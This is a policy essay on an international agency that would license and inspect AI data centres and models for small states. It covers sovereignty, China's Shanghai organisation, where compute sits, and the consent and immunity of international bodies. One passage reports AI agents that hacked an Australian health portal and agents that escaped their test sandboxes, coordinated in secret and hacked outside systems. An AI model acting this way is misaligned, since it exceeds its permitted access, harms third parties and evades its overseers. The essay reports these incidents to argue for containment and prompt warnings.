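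The plan would also create two classes of country. States with leading AI companies would keep their own regulators, while weaker states would receive foreign inspectors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the model for Belfield's rival plan, has a similar division: it recognises five nuclear-weapon states, while its other members promise not to acquire such weapons and accept inspections. An AI agency would at least let a host country change class by training its own staff and taking back the work. But a country with a single data centre might never find that worth the money, and could depend on the agency for decades even though nobody had planned it.

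Foreign inspectors would also see information unrelated to AI. A commercial data centre may hold a government's tax records or its army's files alongside a developer's model, and the customer records that identify who is training a model also identify the centre's other customers. A ministry official could accompany the inspectors, as in the hypothetical licence application, but that would help only if the official understood what the inspectors were reading.

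Some countries, such as Kenya, have data protection laws that restrict what information may leave their territory. Inspectors could read sensitive files on site without copying them. But to detect a training run split between two countries, the agency would have to compare customer records from both, so some information would have to cross a border. The agency might need only each customer's identity, the number of chips and the dates, which a government could accept more easily than a copy of everything.

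Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants small states to have more control over foreign AI. UN News reported that at the November summit in Barbados, she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said the power to stop had to be a condition of the sale. If an international agency only advised, her government could make that decision alone. If the agency issued the licences, Barbados might have to wait for officials abroad to agree that there was an emergency. No government should sign an agreement that takes away its power to suspend a licence immediately.

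### Why a licence is an act of government

These complaints rest on an older idea that governments should decide what is allowed in their own countries. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold, but the town decides whether to build it. Testing an AI model is like the engineer's work, while licensing it is more like the town's decision, because a licence makes lawful something the state otherwise forbids. Whoever can grant a licence can also refuse it, and so decides who may do business in the country.

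The invented health assistant shows why the same evidence can justify different decisions. Suppose it gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 500. A country where nearly everyone can see a doctor within a day might reasonably refuse the licence, while a country where most villages have no doctor might reasonably grant it. If the agency issued licences in both, it would have to apply one tolerance for risk to both populations or choose a separate one for each, and it could not settle that choice by more testing.

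The people who live with the decision should also be able to hold somebody responsible for it. A minister who approves a harmful product may lose office, but residents can't vote out the head of an international agency. Speakers at the Security Council who disagreed about much else shared this premise. Kratsios used it to argue against a global regulator. The British foreign secretary wanted common global standards but said that governments could not outsource their "first duty", protecting their people, to private companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the most important decisions should not be left to San Francisco laboratories alone, and wanted governments accountable to their people to help shape them.

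John Locke made a stricter version of the argument in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He wrote that legislators hold their power from the people, so they may not transfer lawmaking to anyone else. Granting a licence isn't lawmaking, but it comes close if the statute requires only that a model be "safe", because the official who decides what counts as safe is then making the policy.

In many countries, unelected independent regulators approve medicines and banks, so licensing need not be reserved for elected politicians. But a parliament can rewrite its own medicines regulator's mandate or cut its budget, and national courts can often overturn the regulator's decisions. To change the international agency's standards, a host state would need the agreement of other governments. EU countries that transfer aviation licensing to EASA at least share a parliament that can amend the rules.

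The line between technical work and government is also less clear than the bridge example suggests. An agency that reports only "pass" or "fail" has decided for the country which dangers to test for and how many wrong answers a model may give before it fails. The ministry could avoid this by setting the pass mark itself and asking for the measured error rates. That should work for a health assistant. It would be much harder for biological weapons, because a ministry without specialists has little idea how much help from a model is tolerable and would probably copy the agency's threshold.

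### China's organisation in Shanghai

A government that decides to hire outside help may have to choose who provides it. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and its headquarters will be in Shanghai, according to the RCC, a grouping of communications authorities in post-Soviet countries. The first 29 signatories, in July 2026, included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). At least one founder, Brazil, has no AI evaluation body on record, so it might one day want the services of the proposed licensing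 agency.

The number of signatories has since reached 38, and in November China became the first of them to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia.

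According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The RCC lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Klerk.ru adds that it will help members share technology, coordinate their national strategies and run joint research and education projects. China says the organisation will concentrate on practical partnerships and building capacity in the global South.

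None of these functions is equivalent to auditing or licensing companies. For now, the organisation would compete with the agency mainly as a source of standards, training and technology. It could later compete more directly, since a body that has agreed technical standards with 38 governments has done much of the work needed to certify companies against them.

At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, presented his country as a defender of smaller nations. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He argued that exclusive groups that force countries to take sides harm the development of small and medium-sized states and split technical standards, according to etnet's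 *中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that he also defended every country's right to choose AI products based on its own needs and market principles.

China is therefore friendlier than the United States to international institutions for AI, but that doesn't mean it would support the agency. It wants governance based on consensus, which would let any government, including China's, block a standard it disliked. A right to choose products freely would also conflict with conditional market access. If China were uncertified, a poor country might have to stop using Chinese models it had chosen because they were cheap. Fu would presumably call the group of certified countries exclusive.

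### Why a state might have to choose

A government that belongs to the Chinese organisation might still be able to hire the agency's inspectors, but their work would create difficulties. Suppose a small state hosts American chips and rents them to a Chinese developer. Washington has made accusations over the chips used to train Kimi K3, so it would want to know what the inspectors found. Beijing might see the same inspection as help in enforcing American export controls. Even if the inspectors asked only who was renting the chips, one of the two governments would resent the answer.

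The United States or China could also make its own help conditional. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports that in June, at a summit of American partners in Washington, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies. A government that wanted American chips might be reluctant to let inspectors from a Shanghai organisation near them, and one that relied on Chinese training and open models might be reluctant to admit inspectors it associated with the West. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, compares the rivalry over AI to the Cold War rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

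Two sets of standards would be costly even if no one made countries choose between them. A data centre that served both American and Chinese developers might need two inspections and two kinds of monitoring equipment. A large operator could afford both, but a country with one site might meet only one set of standards and lose half its customers.

Competition between inspectors would let a client government bargain over price, local staff and influence on the standards. But the government could also pick the more lenient inspector, which would again give companies a reason to move to countries with lax checks.

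### What remains if the state asks

Proponents can reply that the agency gets involved only when the host state asks, and that the state keeps the power to enforce and can end the agreement. This answers Kratsios's point about who has the right to decide well. A parliament that passes a licensing law and hires outside inspectors is regulating on its people's behalf, as he told other countries to do. Hiring experts is also a sensible response to not understanding a technology. The reply doesn't address his preference for permissionless innovation, which is a reason to oppose any licence, whoever issues it.

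The reply also addresses much of the worry about foreign inspectors, provided the statute limits where they may go and the ministry can dismiss them individually. It does little to address the worry about rules written elsewhere, because a government can invite inspectors without any say in their standards. Proponents would have to offer more, such as giving every country that uses the service, including those with no regulator, a vote on the standards and a right to add local requirements.

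A government would find it hard to use its freedom to leave. If it gave a year's notice, it would need trained inspectors by the end of that year. If they weren't ready, it might lose its certificate, and with it the data centre's customers. Without trained local staff, the government would probably renew even if it was dissatisfied. The agreement could make leaving easier by requiring the agency to train a minimum number of them from the start.

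The difficulty with rival powers is the least affected, because requesting inspectors would itself look like taking a side. An agency that included both the United States and China would reduce the problem, but Washington doesn't want a global regulator and Beijing wants decisions by consensus. A government could instead ask for help only with matters that neither power cares much about, such as testing health advice in local languages, but it would then have to inspect its data centre without the agency.

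The argument that licensing is an act of government is much weaker if the ministry makes the licensing decision. It still counts against the default rule that seemed best in the invented application, under which the agency's finding takes effect unless the ministry objects within 30 days. A government that did nothing for a month could license a company without anyone in the country deciding to. Requiring a minister's signature for each licence would fix this, and refusals could still take effect by default.

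## Does missing oversight in these countries put anyone at risk?

Sceptics think most of these countries have nothing to license, so it hardly matters who would issue the licences. A few companies in the United States and China make nearly all frontier models, and sceptics argue that the controls belong there and that an inspectorate in a small state would receive no applications. Proponents reply that chips and freely downloadable models are spreading, and that developers could move to places without rules. The answer depends on whether the risk comes from a company training a dangerous model in the country, a company selling one there, or harm arriving from abroad.

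### The argument for control at the source

Figures on where frontier models are made support the sceptics. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, counts 164 frontier models from 2025, of which Chinese organisations released 79, American ones 68 and the rest of the world 17. Concentration by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026 on the usual index, where a monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal rivals score 5,000, although the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, also finds that only a handful of countries have the computing, data, talent and capital to build competitive frontier models.

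Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, argues that the UN has so far treated AI as something countries receive, and that it has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. The IAEA sends inspectors into plants that handle nuclear material, which gives countries without nuclear programmes an assurance they could not have produced themselves. A UN evaluation unit with access to the frontier laboratories could give countries the same kind of assurance about AI without posting inspectors around the world.

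But the unit would need access to the laboratories. Accascina concedes that neither the United States nor China seems very willing to allow this, but is hopeful because Washington and Moscow seemed just as unlikely to agree on nuclear inspections in 1953. The IAEA opened four years later. A fallback agency can't fill this gap, because the two countries that make most of the models are the least likely to ask for its help. If all the danger comes from their laboratories, the agency would be working in the wrong countries.

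### Where the computing is

The figure of 33 host countries comes from a 2025 Oxford study by Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the figure as 32. Deloitte quotes Oxford research that puts it at 34, with only 24 of those countries having computing suitable for training. The other ten can presumably only run finished models.

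AI computing capacity is even more concentrated than the count suggests. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 13.8 gigawatts in 2024, with 67% of it in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks chips through customs records, estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. According to the World Bank, low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the capacity in shared commercial data centres in June 2025. The sceptics are therefore right that most of the roughly 150 countries with no evaluation body have no frontier training to license.

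Even a small share of the world's capacity can matter. If each chip and its cooling need about 1.4 kilowatts, the hypothetical data centre with 20,000 chips would draw 28 megawatts. At that rate, 1% of the world's 2024 capacity would power almost five such sites. Each could train a model past the EU's threshold, though probably not to the level of the strongest models of 2026.

Much larger sites may follow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists the gigawatt-scale projects that companies and governments have announced in six countries outside the United States, China and Europe:

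| Country | Announced capacity (gigawatts) | AI evaluation body on record |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | No, though its AI authority can enforce rules |
| India | 5 | Yes |
| South Korea | 4 | Yes |
| Canada | 3.6 | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 | Outside the comparison by Schwab and colleagues |
| Brazil | 2.5 | No |

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Brazil account for 11 of the 23.6 gigawatts. These are announced plans, and according to the forecast, projects of this size may be riskier there than in the United States or Europe. But even a third of those 11 gigawatts would equal more than a quarter of the world's AI capacity in 2024.

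The two Gulf states would be odd clients for a service meant for countries that can't afford experts, since they could easily pay for their own inspectors. The service would better suit a country with a few medium-sized data centres and a tighter budget. Thailand, where the developer of Kimi K3 may have rented its chips, probably comes closer to that.

The US government can also regulate many foreign data centres through their owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The government could order these five companies to identify large customers using their chips in any country, without an international agency. The order would not cover smaller foreign operators or Chinese-owned sites.

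### Whether developers move to escape rules

Developers have moved training abroad to get round export controls. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes Chinese engineers who carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and rented servers there with advanced Nvidia chips. Chips have also moved from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

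Safety rules were not the reason in any of these cases. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* asserts that permissive jurisdictions exploit the gaps between national rules, but it names no company that has relocated. It is therefore still a prediction that developers will move to escape safety rules. The Malaysian case makes it believable, because it shows that a developer can shift a training run abroad with little more than luggage and a rental contract. Safety rules have also been mild so far, so the fact that developers have stayed put is weak evidence of what they would do under strict ones.

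People who fear relocation often compare AI with shipping and tax, because shipowners register vessels in countries with undemanding rules and companies book profits where taxes are low. The analogy fits developers better than data centres. A data centre needs land, chips and a grid connection, so it can't be moved once it is running, but the developer that rents it can do its next training run elsewhere.

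For the data centre itself, the speed of licensing seems to matter more to companies than the strictness of the rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of the centre's value. Companies should therefore be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a year sooner. At that rate, a three-month licensing delay would cost about $125 million. An experienced international inspectorate that answered in three weeks would drive away less business than a new ministry that took a year. A country where developers wait years for electricity would be unlikely to attract them by abolishing its safety rules.

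For training, fallback provision would help a host state whose oversight is weak because it lacks staff. A government that keeps its rules weak to attract customers wouldn't ask for that help, and only outside pressure, such as conditional market access, could get it to tighten its rules.

### Products and published weights

Countries with no large data centres can still face risks from the AI their residents use, and for some of that AI there is no company they could license. On OpenRouter, a service programmers use to send requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, drew about 66% of activity in July 2026, against 33% for American developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, so the Chinese share is probably lower elsewhere.

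No government can recall a model's weights once they are published, so the check before publication matters most. This is another reason to regulate models where they are developed. A small state could still license a business that builds a product on such a model, such as a bank that uses it to screen loan applications, and the agency could test that product.

A government doesn't always need testing to deal with a harmful AI system. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, including children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, in Malaysia's case months before the country announced its testing institute. According to Just Security, xAI responded by blocking such images where they were illegal. The harm was obvious without testing, so governments needed a law and the will to use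 it. A fallback agency would be more useful for faults that are hard to see, such as a loan model that gives applicants from one region lower scores, but only if the country had a law against such faults.

### When another government decides who gets access

A deployment licence is also of little use if the product becomes unavailable. When the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Fable had been available to hundreds of millions of people.

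Two weeks later the US government let about a hundred American institutions use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The EU had secured an offer of Mythos after weeks of negotiation but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

This gives the sceptics some support. With one letter to one company, the US government took a model away from users in every country, which no small state's licensing system could have done. But it acted for its own national security, and other countries had no say in the suspension or in who got access first. Officials worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could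 also find. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users still lost access to the model. An audit by the international agency wouldn't have protected their access either. A licence allows a company to sell a product, but it can't make the company or its home government keep that product available.

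If the courts uphold the order, the US government could also use the same reasoning to restrict any American model that foreigners use online. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada is suing to overturn the order.

The agency could help a little here by testing substitutes in advance. If a country's clinics relied on a health assistant built on Fable, the ministry could license a second version that ran on an open-weight model and switch to it the same day, though its answers might be worse. The second version would cost extra, but far less than building a national model.

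### Harm that arrives from abroad

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent from the American company OpenAI entered an Australian government health portal, even though Australia has more defences than most countries, including a cyber intelligence agency and an AI safety institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked some of the safeguards in its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one health agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read internal files and created a small test file.

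OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach was harder to excuse. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and staff noticed the message about a day and a half later. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

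No Australian licence would have stopped the OpenAI agent that hacked the government's health portal, because OpenAI wasn't selling the agent to Australians and it reached the portal over the internet, as any visitor could. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents got into outside systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

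All four developers are American, and these incidents are the best evidence for regulating developers in their home country. The US government could require them to seal off their test environments and warn victims promptly, while Australia could only investigate afterwards. Australia's inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, suggested that governments enforce existing laws against computer intrusion before they write new ones for AI.

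The fallback service could prevent a similar incident if the developer ran its agents on chips in a state that used the service. The host state's licence could require the developer to cut test environments off from the internet, and the agency's inspectors could check that it had. The inspectors would need to examine how the developer tested its models as well as how much computing it used for training. Most of the people protected would live in other countries, which may be a reason for those countries to help pay for the service.

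Faster warnings would help potential victims more than licensing would. Just Security proposes that AI safety institutes commit to exchanging data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. In October, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), but a report to Washington might still reach the victim late. Just Security's proposed network would also leave out countries with no institute. The agency could receive warnings for these countries and help their officials repair affected systems without having any power over companies.

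### Evidence that would decide it

The best evidence on training would be a record of where large runs take place. If data centre operators everywhere had to report the country and customer for each run above 10^25 FLOP, a few years of reports would show how many took place in states with no evaluation body. Two or three a year could hardly justify a permanent inspectorate, but several dozen would seriously weaken the sceptics' case. A quicker option would be a pilot in which one or two host states invite inspectors into their largest data centres to check whether the customers are the ones named on the contracts.

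Nobody can properly measure whether developers relocate to avoid regulation until some country introduces a rule strict enough to make them consider moving, such as a licence requirement for training on its territory. Researchers could then compare where the same developers rented chips before and after the rule, and how often the new location had weaker rules. They would have to account for differences in the supply of electricity and chips, because a developer might have moved to get power sooner rather than to avoid the licence.

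Incident reports would be more useful if they recorded where the agent was running as well as whose system it entered. An agency that serves small states can't do much to contain agents that break into foreign systems if those agents run almost entirely in the United States. But if developers start running them on rented chips in countries with no inspectors, those countries' lack of oversight will put people elsewhere at risk.

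## Does a state's consent make the agency's authority legitimate?

Under the proposal, an international agency's right to send inspectors comes from the host state, which asks for the service and can later end it. If developers start running risky systems in countries with no inspectors, people elsewhere will want inspectors there, but that alone wouldn't entitle the agency to send any. Scholars of international law and politics disagree about how much a state's request can justify, especially when its government is poor, under pressure or unelected.

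### What a government grants

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define international delegation as a grant of authority by at least two states to an international body to make decisions or act. This covers an agency founded by several states, but not a government's hiring of a private testing firm. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes.

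Bradley and Kelley list eight kinds of authority that states hand over, from research and advice to lawmaking. An agency that inspected data centres and advised ministries would have two of the milder kinds, monitoring and advice. It would gain regulatory authority if it could also rewrite its own standards. Licensing companies isn't among the eight, though Bradley and Kelley don't claim the list is complete.

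How much authority a state grants also depends on whether the body's decisions are binding, whether anyone can enforce them, and how independent the body is. A body is more independent when its mandate is vague, oversight is light, its funds are separate, and leaving is difficult. But some members have more control than others. The United States, for example, has far more influence over the World Bank than most members do. The agency could therefore be independent of a small host state but responsive to a large founding member.

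Even advice can be hard to refuse. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, set up by two UN agencies, publishes voluntary food standards. World trade rules treat those standards as the norm, so a country that wants stricter ones must produce scientific evidence for them. The EU lost a dispute over hormones in beef on this point. Conditional market access could make the agency's advice similarly hard to refuse. A minister could legally ignore a finding, but the country might then lose its certificate.

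Hathaway (2008) argues in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* that delegating is often better understood as a way for states to use their sovereign authority, because they agree to these arrangements and can usually revoke them. Hathaway considers the power to revoke even more important than the original consent. The paper responds to critics who think states lose sovereignty whenever they delegate.

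Krasner (2004), in *The Hole in the Whole*, divides sovereignty into three parts: the recognised right to make agreements, freedom from outside interference, and the ability to govern effectively at home. Under what Krasner calls shared sovereignty, a government uses its right to make agreements to let outsiders into part of its administration, in the hope of governing better. A ministry that admitted the agency's inspectors would give up some privacy but learn what was happening in its data centre.

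### Where consent falls short

The official who signs an agreement with the agency may not speak for the country. Hathaway points out that a treaty sometimes needs fewer approvals than an ordinary law, which tempts governments to use treaties for policies they can't pass at home. Research on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that governments were more likely to seek its loans, and the conditions attached, when more people at home could block their policies. A minister whose licensing bill had failed in parliament might likewise try to introduce licensing through an agreement with the agency. Hathaway proposes approving international agreements by the same procedure as domestic laws.

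A state can request international help and end up with an institution it never ratified, as happened in Lebanon. Ciorciari recounts in *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States* that the Lebanese government asked the UN for help setting up a mixed tribunal to try the killers of a former prime minister. Political conflict at home prevented ratification, and the UN Security Council then created the tribunal by its own resolution.

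A state's consent can also become outdated, because an agreement binds later governments, even after a revolution. Hathaway counted 261 new constitutions since 1960 among 187 states. At that rate, if the agency had forty client states, about one would adopt a new constitution every year. Under the general rule in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't leave a treaty on its own unless the treaty provides for it, so the agency's agreements would need an exit clause.

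The agency may also change after a state consents to its authority. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote can change which substances all members must control, even those that voted against the change. If the agency could lower its computing threshold in this way, companies might need a licence even though the host state's parliament had never meant to license them. Hathaway replies that governments often delegate because they want an institution to adapt, but accepts that consent is a poor defence when the institution takes powers nobody expected.

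*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule, as distinct from a widespread belief that an institution has that right. The public might trust an agency that has no right to give orders. Their main conditions for legitimacy, as summarised in Karlsson Schaffer's critique, *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (2010), are that democratic states continue to consent and that the institution meets minimum moral requirements, such as respecting basic human rights. Buchanan and Keohane also want outsiders to have enough information to judge and contest what the institution does.

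Others give more weight to acceptance or results than to consent. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which also proposes an AI agency and calls it the IAIO, Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue that legal rules get their legitimacy mainly from social acceptance, and that international rules must bridge moral differences between cultures to win it. Ciorciari argues that consent is rarely enough in fragile states, because their governments bargain from weakness, and that outsiders have to earn legitimacy by providing much better services than the state did.

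These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any request for the agency's help:

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who consented? | Parliament, by the procedure it uses for ordinary laws | One minister or the president |
| Could they refuse? | Yes, and the country had other ways to get certified | Only at a ruinous cost |
| Can they withdraw? | Yes, after a notice period, with local staff ready to take over | There is no exit clause, or nobody else can do the work |
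| Who can challenge a decision? | Companies and injured people, before independent judges | Nobody outside the agency |
| Do affected people have a say? | They can read the findings and object before a decision | Only the ministry and the company take part |

Few real arrangements would have reassuring answers to all five questions. A good answer to one can sometimes make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a government that had little choice about signing may be able to leave easily later.

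### A request made to keep the chips coming

Suppose the small state with the 20,000-chip data centre asks for inspectors because exporters will sell advanced chips only to states with certified oversight. Its parliament approves the agreement, but everyone knows that without it the data centre would become obsolete.

Hathaway compares two cases of states consenting under pressure. In the 1850s Commodore Matthew Perry took American warships into Tokyo Bay and returned with a larger force, and Japan agreed to open its ports. International law now treats an agreement obtained by such threats as void. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that Mexico joined the North American Free Trade Agreement because a trade deal between Canada and the United States would have left it worse off if it stayed out. Hathaway thinks Mexico's consent was still valid, because it had no right to stop its neighbours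 from trading with each other.

The distinction comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick and later writers. In the most common version, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than they ought to be. A country with no prior right to buy advanced chips is therefore in Mexico's position when exporters set conditions. The exporters' proposal would look more like a threat if they also withheld spare parts the operator had already paid for, or blocked the country's clothing exports because a designer had used an uncertified model. Hathaway notes that coordinated economic sanctions can be as forceful as a gun, but the Vienna Convention voids only agreements obtained by military threats. Its negotiators condemned economic coercion in a separate declaration.

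The hard part is deciding what a country is entitled to. If trade agreements already guarantee a country access to a market, closing that market to it takes away a right. A host state would want a ruling on whether it has that right before signing.

Krasner thinks such arrangements are more legitimate when they appear to result from equal bargaining. In 1881 the Ottoman Empire, which could no longer pay its foreign debts, accepted a council whose members were mostly chosen by its creditors. The council controlled several sources of revenue, including the salt and tobacco monopolies. Greece accepted a similar commission after losing a war with the Ottomans. Neither government was happy with its arrangement, but both kept to them because breaking them would have cut off new loans. An AI agency backed by market pressure could be equally durable and unpopular.

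When a country joins also matters. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries might start the scheme and admit others later. Latecomers would face Mexico's choice, with the rules already written and the disadvantages of staying out growing as more countries joined. Trager and colleagues also want countries without leading AI companies represented on the organisation's board, which would help latecomers most if their representatives could reopen the standards.

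Exporters can reasonably press a country to have its data centre checked without dictating who does the checking. The country would have a real choice about using the agency if exporters also accepted certificates from its own inspectors, a regional body or another state's regulator, but little choice if they accepted only the agency's. Pressure over chips could at most justify the checks that exporters need. It shouldn't be used to make the country hand over decisions about health assistants or loan software.

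### A government that nobody elected

Bradley and Kelley describe delegation as a chain that normally starts with citizens, runs through the legislature and the executive, and ends at the international body. In a dictatorship the first link is missing. The government can still sign an agreement that is valid under international law, but Buchanan and Keohane wouldn't count its signature as the people's consent.

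The World Bank agreed to support an oil pipeline from Chad through Cameroon on condition that both governments accept new controls. In 1998, Chad passed a law committing much of its oil income to social projects. The money would go into an escrow account overseen by a board that included members of civil society. In 2004, Krasner called the arrangement an "anemic" example of shared sovereignty. The rating organisation Freedom House had classed both countries as not free.

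Once the oil money was flowing, Chad's government loosened the law, and in 2008 the World Bank ended its involvement. The Bank had the most influence before the pipeline was built. Chip exporters would likewise have less influence once a data centre was full of new chips, although they could still refuse to sell the next generation.

The agency might still do some good in such a country. Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that an institution can have some legitimacy because of its benefits, even if it is undemocratic and nobody agreed to it under fair conditions. Inspectors who find an illegal training run protect people in that country and abroad, whoever is in power.

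Licensing products is more dangerous. A government could ban a chatbot as unsafe because it criticised the president, then cite the agency's involvement as proof that the ban was technical. Inspectors could also find the name of an opposition newspaper in a data centre's customer records. The agency should therefore offer such governments only checks on large training runs and on dangers such as biological weapons, with no tests of political content and no customer names beyond those the checks require. It should publish the agreement and let it lapse if the country adopts a new constitution, unless the new parliament renews it. Refusing to work there at all would keep the agency from taking any part in such abuses, but it would leave the data centre unchecked.

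### Who answers for a wrong finding

Suppose the agency's inspectors misread the power meters and report that a developer is secretly training a second model. The ministry cuts the electricity for three weeks, and the operator loses its rental income. The operator can sue the ministry, but the ministry relied on the agency's report and will want the agency to pay.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on the responsibility of international organisations in 2011. Under these articles, an organisation that breaches an international obligation must repair the harm. If a state lends officials to an organisation, the organisation is responsible for what they do while it has effective control over them. A member state can't escape its own obligations by getting an organisation to do what the state itself may not do. For instance, a host state with a duty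 to respect privacy couldn't avoid it by leaving searches to the agency.

The articles would be of limited help to the operator. They aren't a treaty, and they mainly concern claims by states and organisations, so they don't give a private company a court where it can bring a claim. Carelessness isn't automatically a breach of international law either. The agreement between the ministry and the agency should therefore include a duty to take reasonable care, so that a careless audit would breach the agreement.

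Immunity is the larger obstacle, because most international organisations are immune to some degree from suit in national courts, so that no member can control them through its courts. People harmed by an organisation may therefore find no court that will hear their claims, as happened to cholera victims in Haiti.

In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal, whose sewage had contaminated a river. The epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people and made about 800,000 ill. Lawyers for some 5,000 victims filed claims with the UN in 2011. The UN refused to consider them in 2013 because, it said, they would require a review of political and policy matters. Victims then sued in New York, where a federal court dismissed the case because of the UN's immunity. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016. That December the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon,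 apologised for the UN's role and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help those affected. Donors gave only a small fraction of the money.

Haiti consented to the peacekeeping mission through an agreement that an unelected interim government signed in 2004. The agreement provided for a standing commission to hear claims from Haitians, but no one ever set it up.

*Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 2019, concerned work even closer to the agency's. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, had lent a company $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. The loan agreement required the company to protect the environment. Local fishermen and farmers said that the plant had damaged their water, air and livelihoods, and that the IFC had failed to supervise the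 project properly. The IFC's internal watchdog had also criticised its supervision.

The Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that American law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. Lower courts later ruled against the villagers anyway, finding that the conduct central to the case had taken place in India, not the United States, so the exception for commercial activities didn't apply.

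An agency that charged for audits might be open to some suits in American courts after *Jam*, because private firms sell audits too. Only governments issue licences, so the agency would more probably be immune from suits over licensing. The founding states could also write broader immunity into its charter. Without some other remedy, companies and residents might have the least protection against licensing decisions, which would be the agency's greatest power.

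### What a claims panel would change

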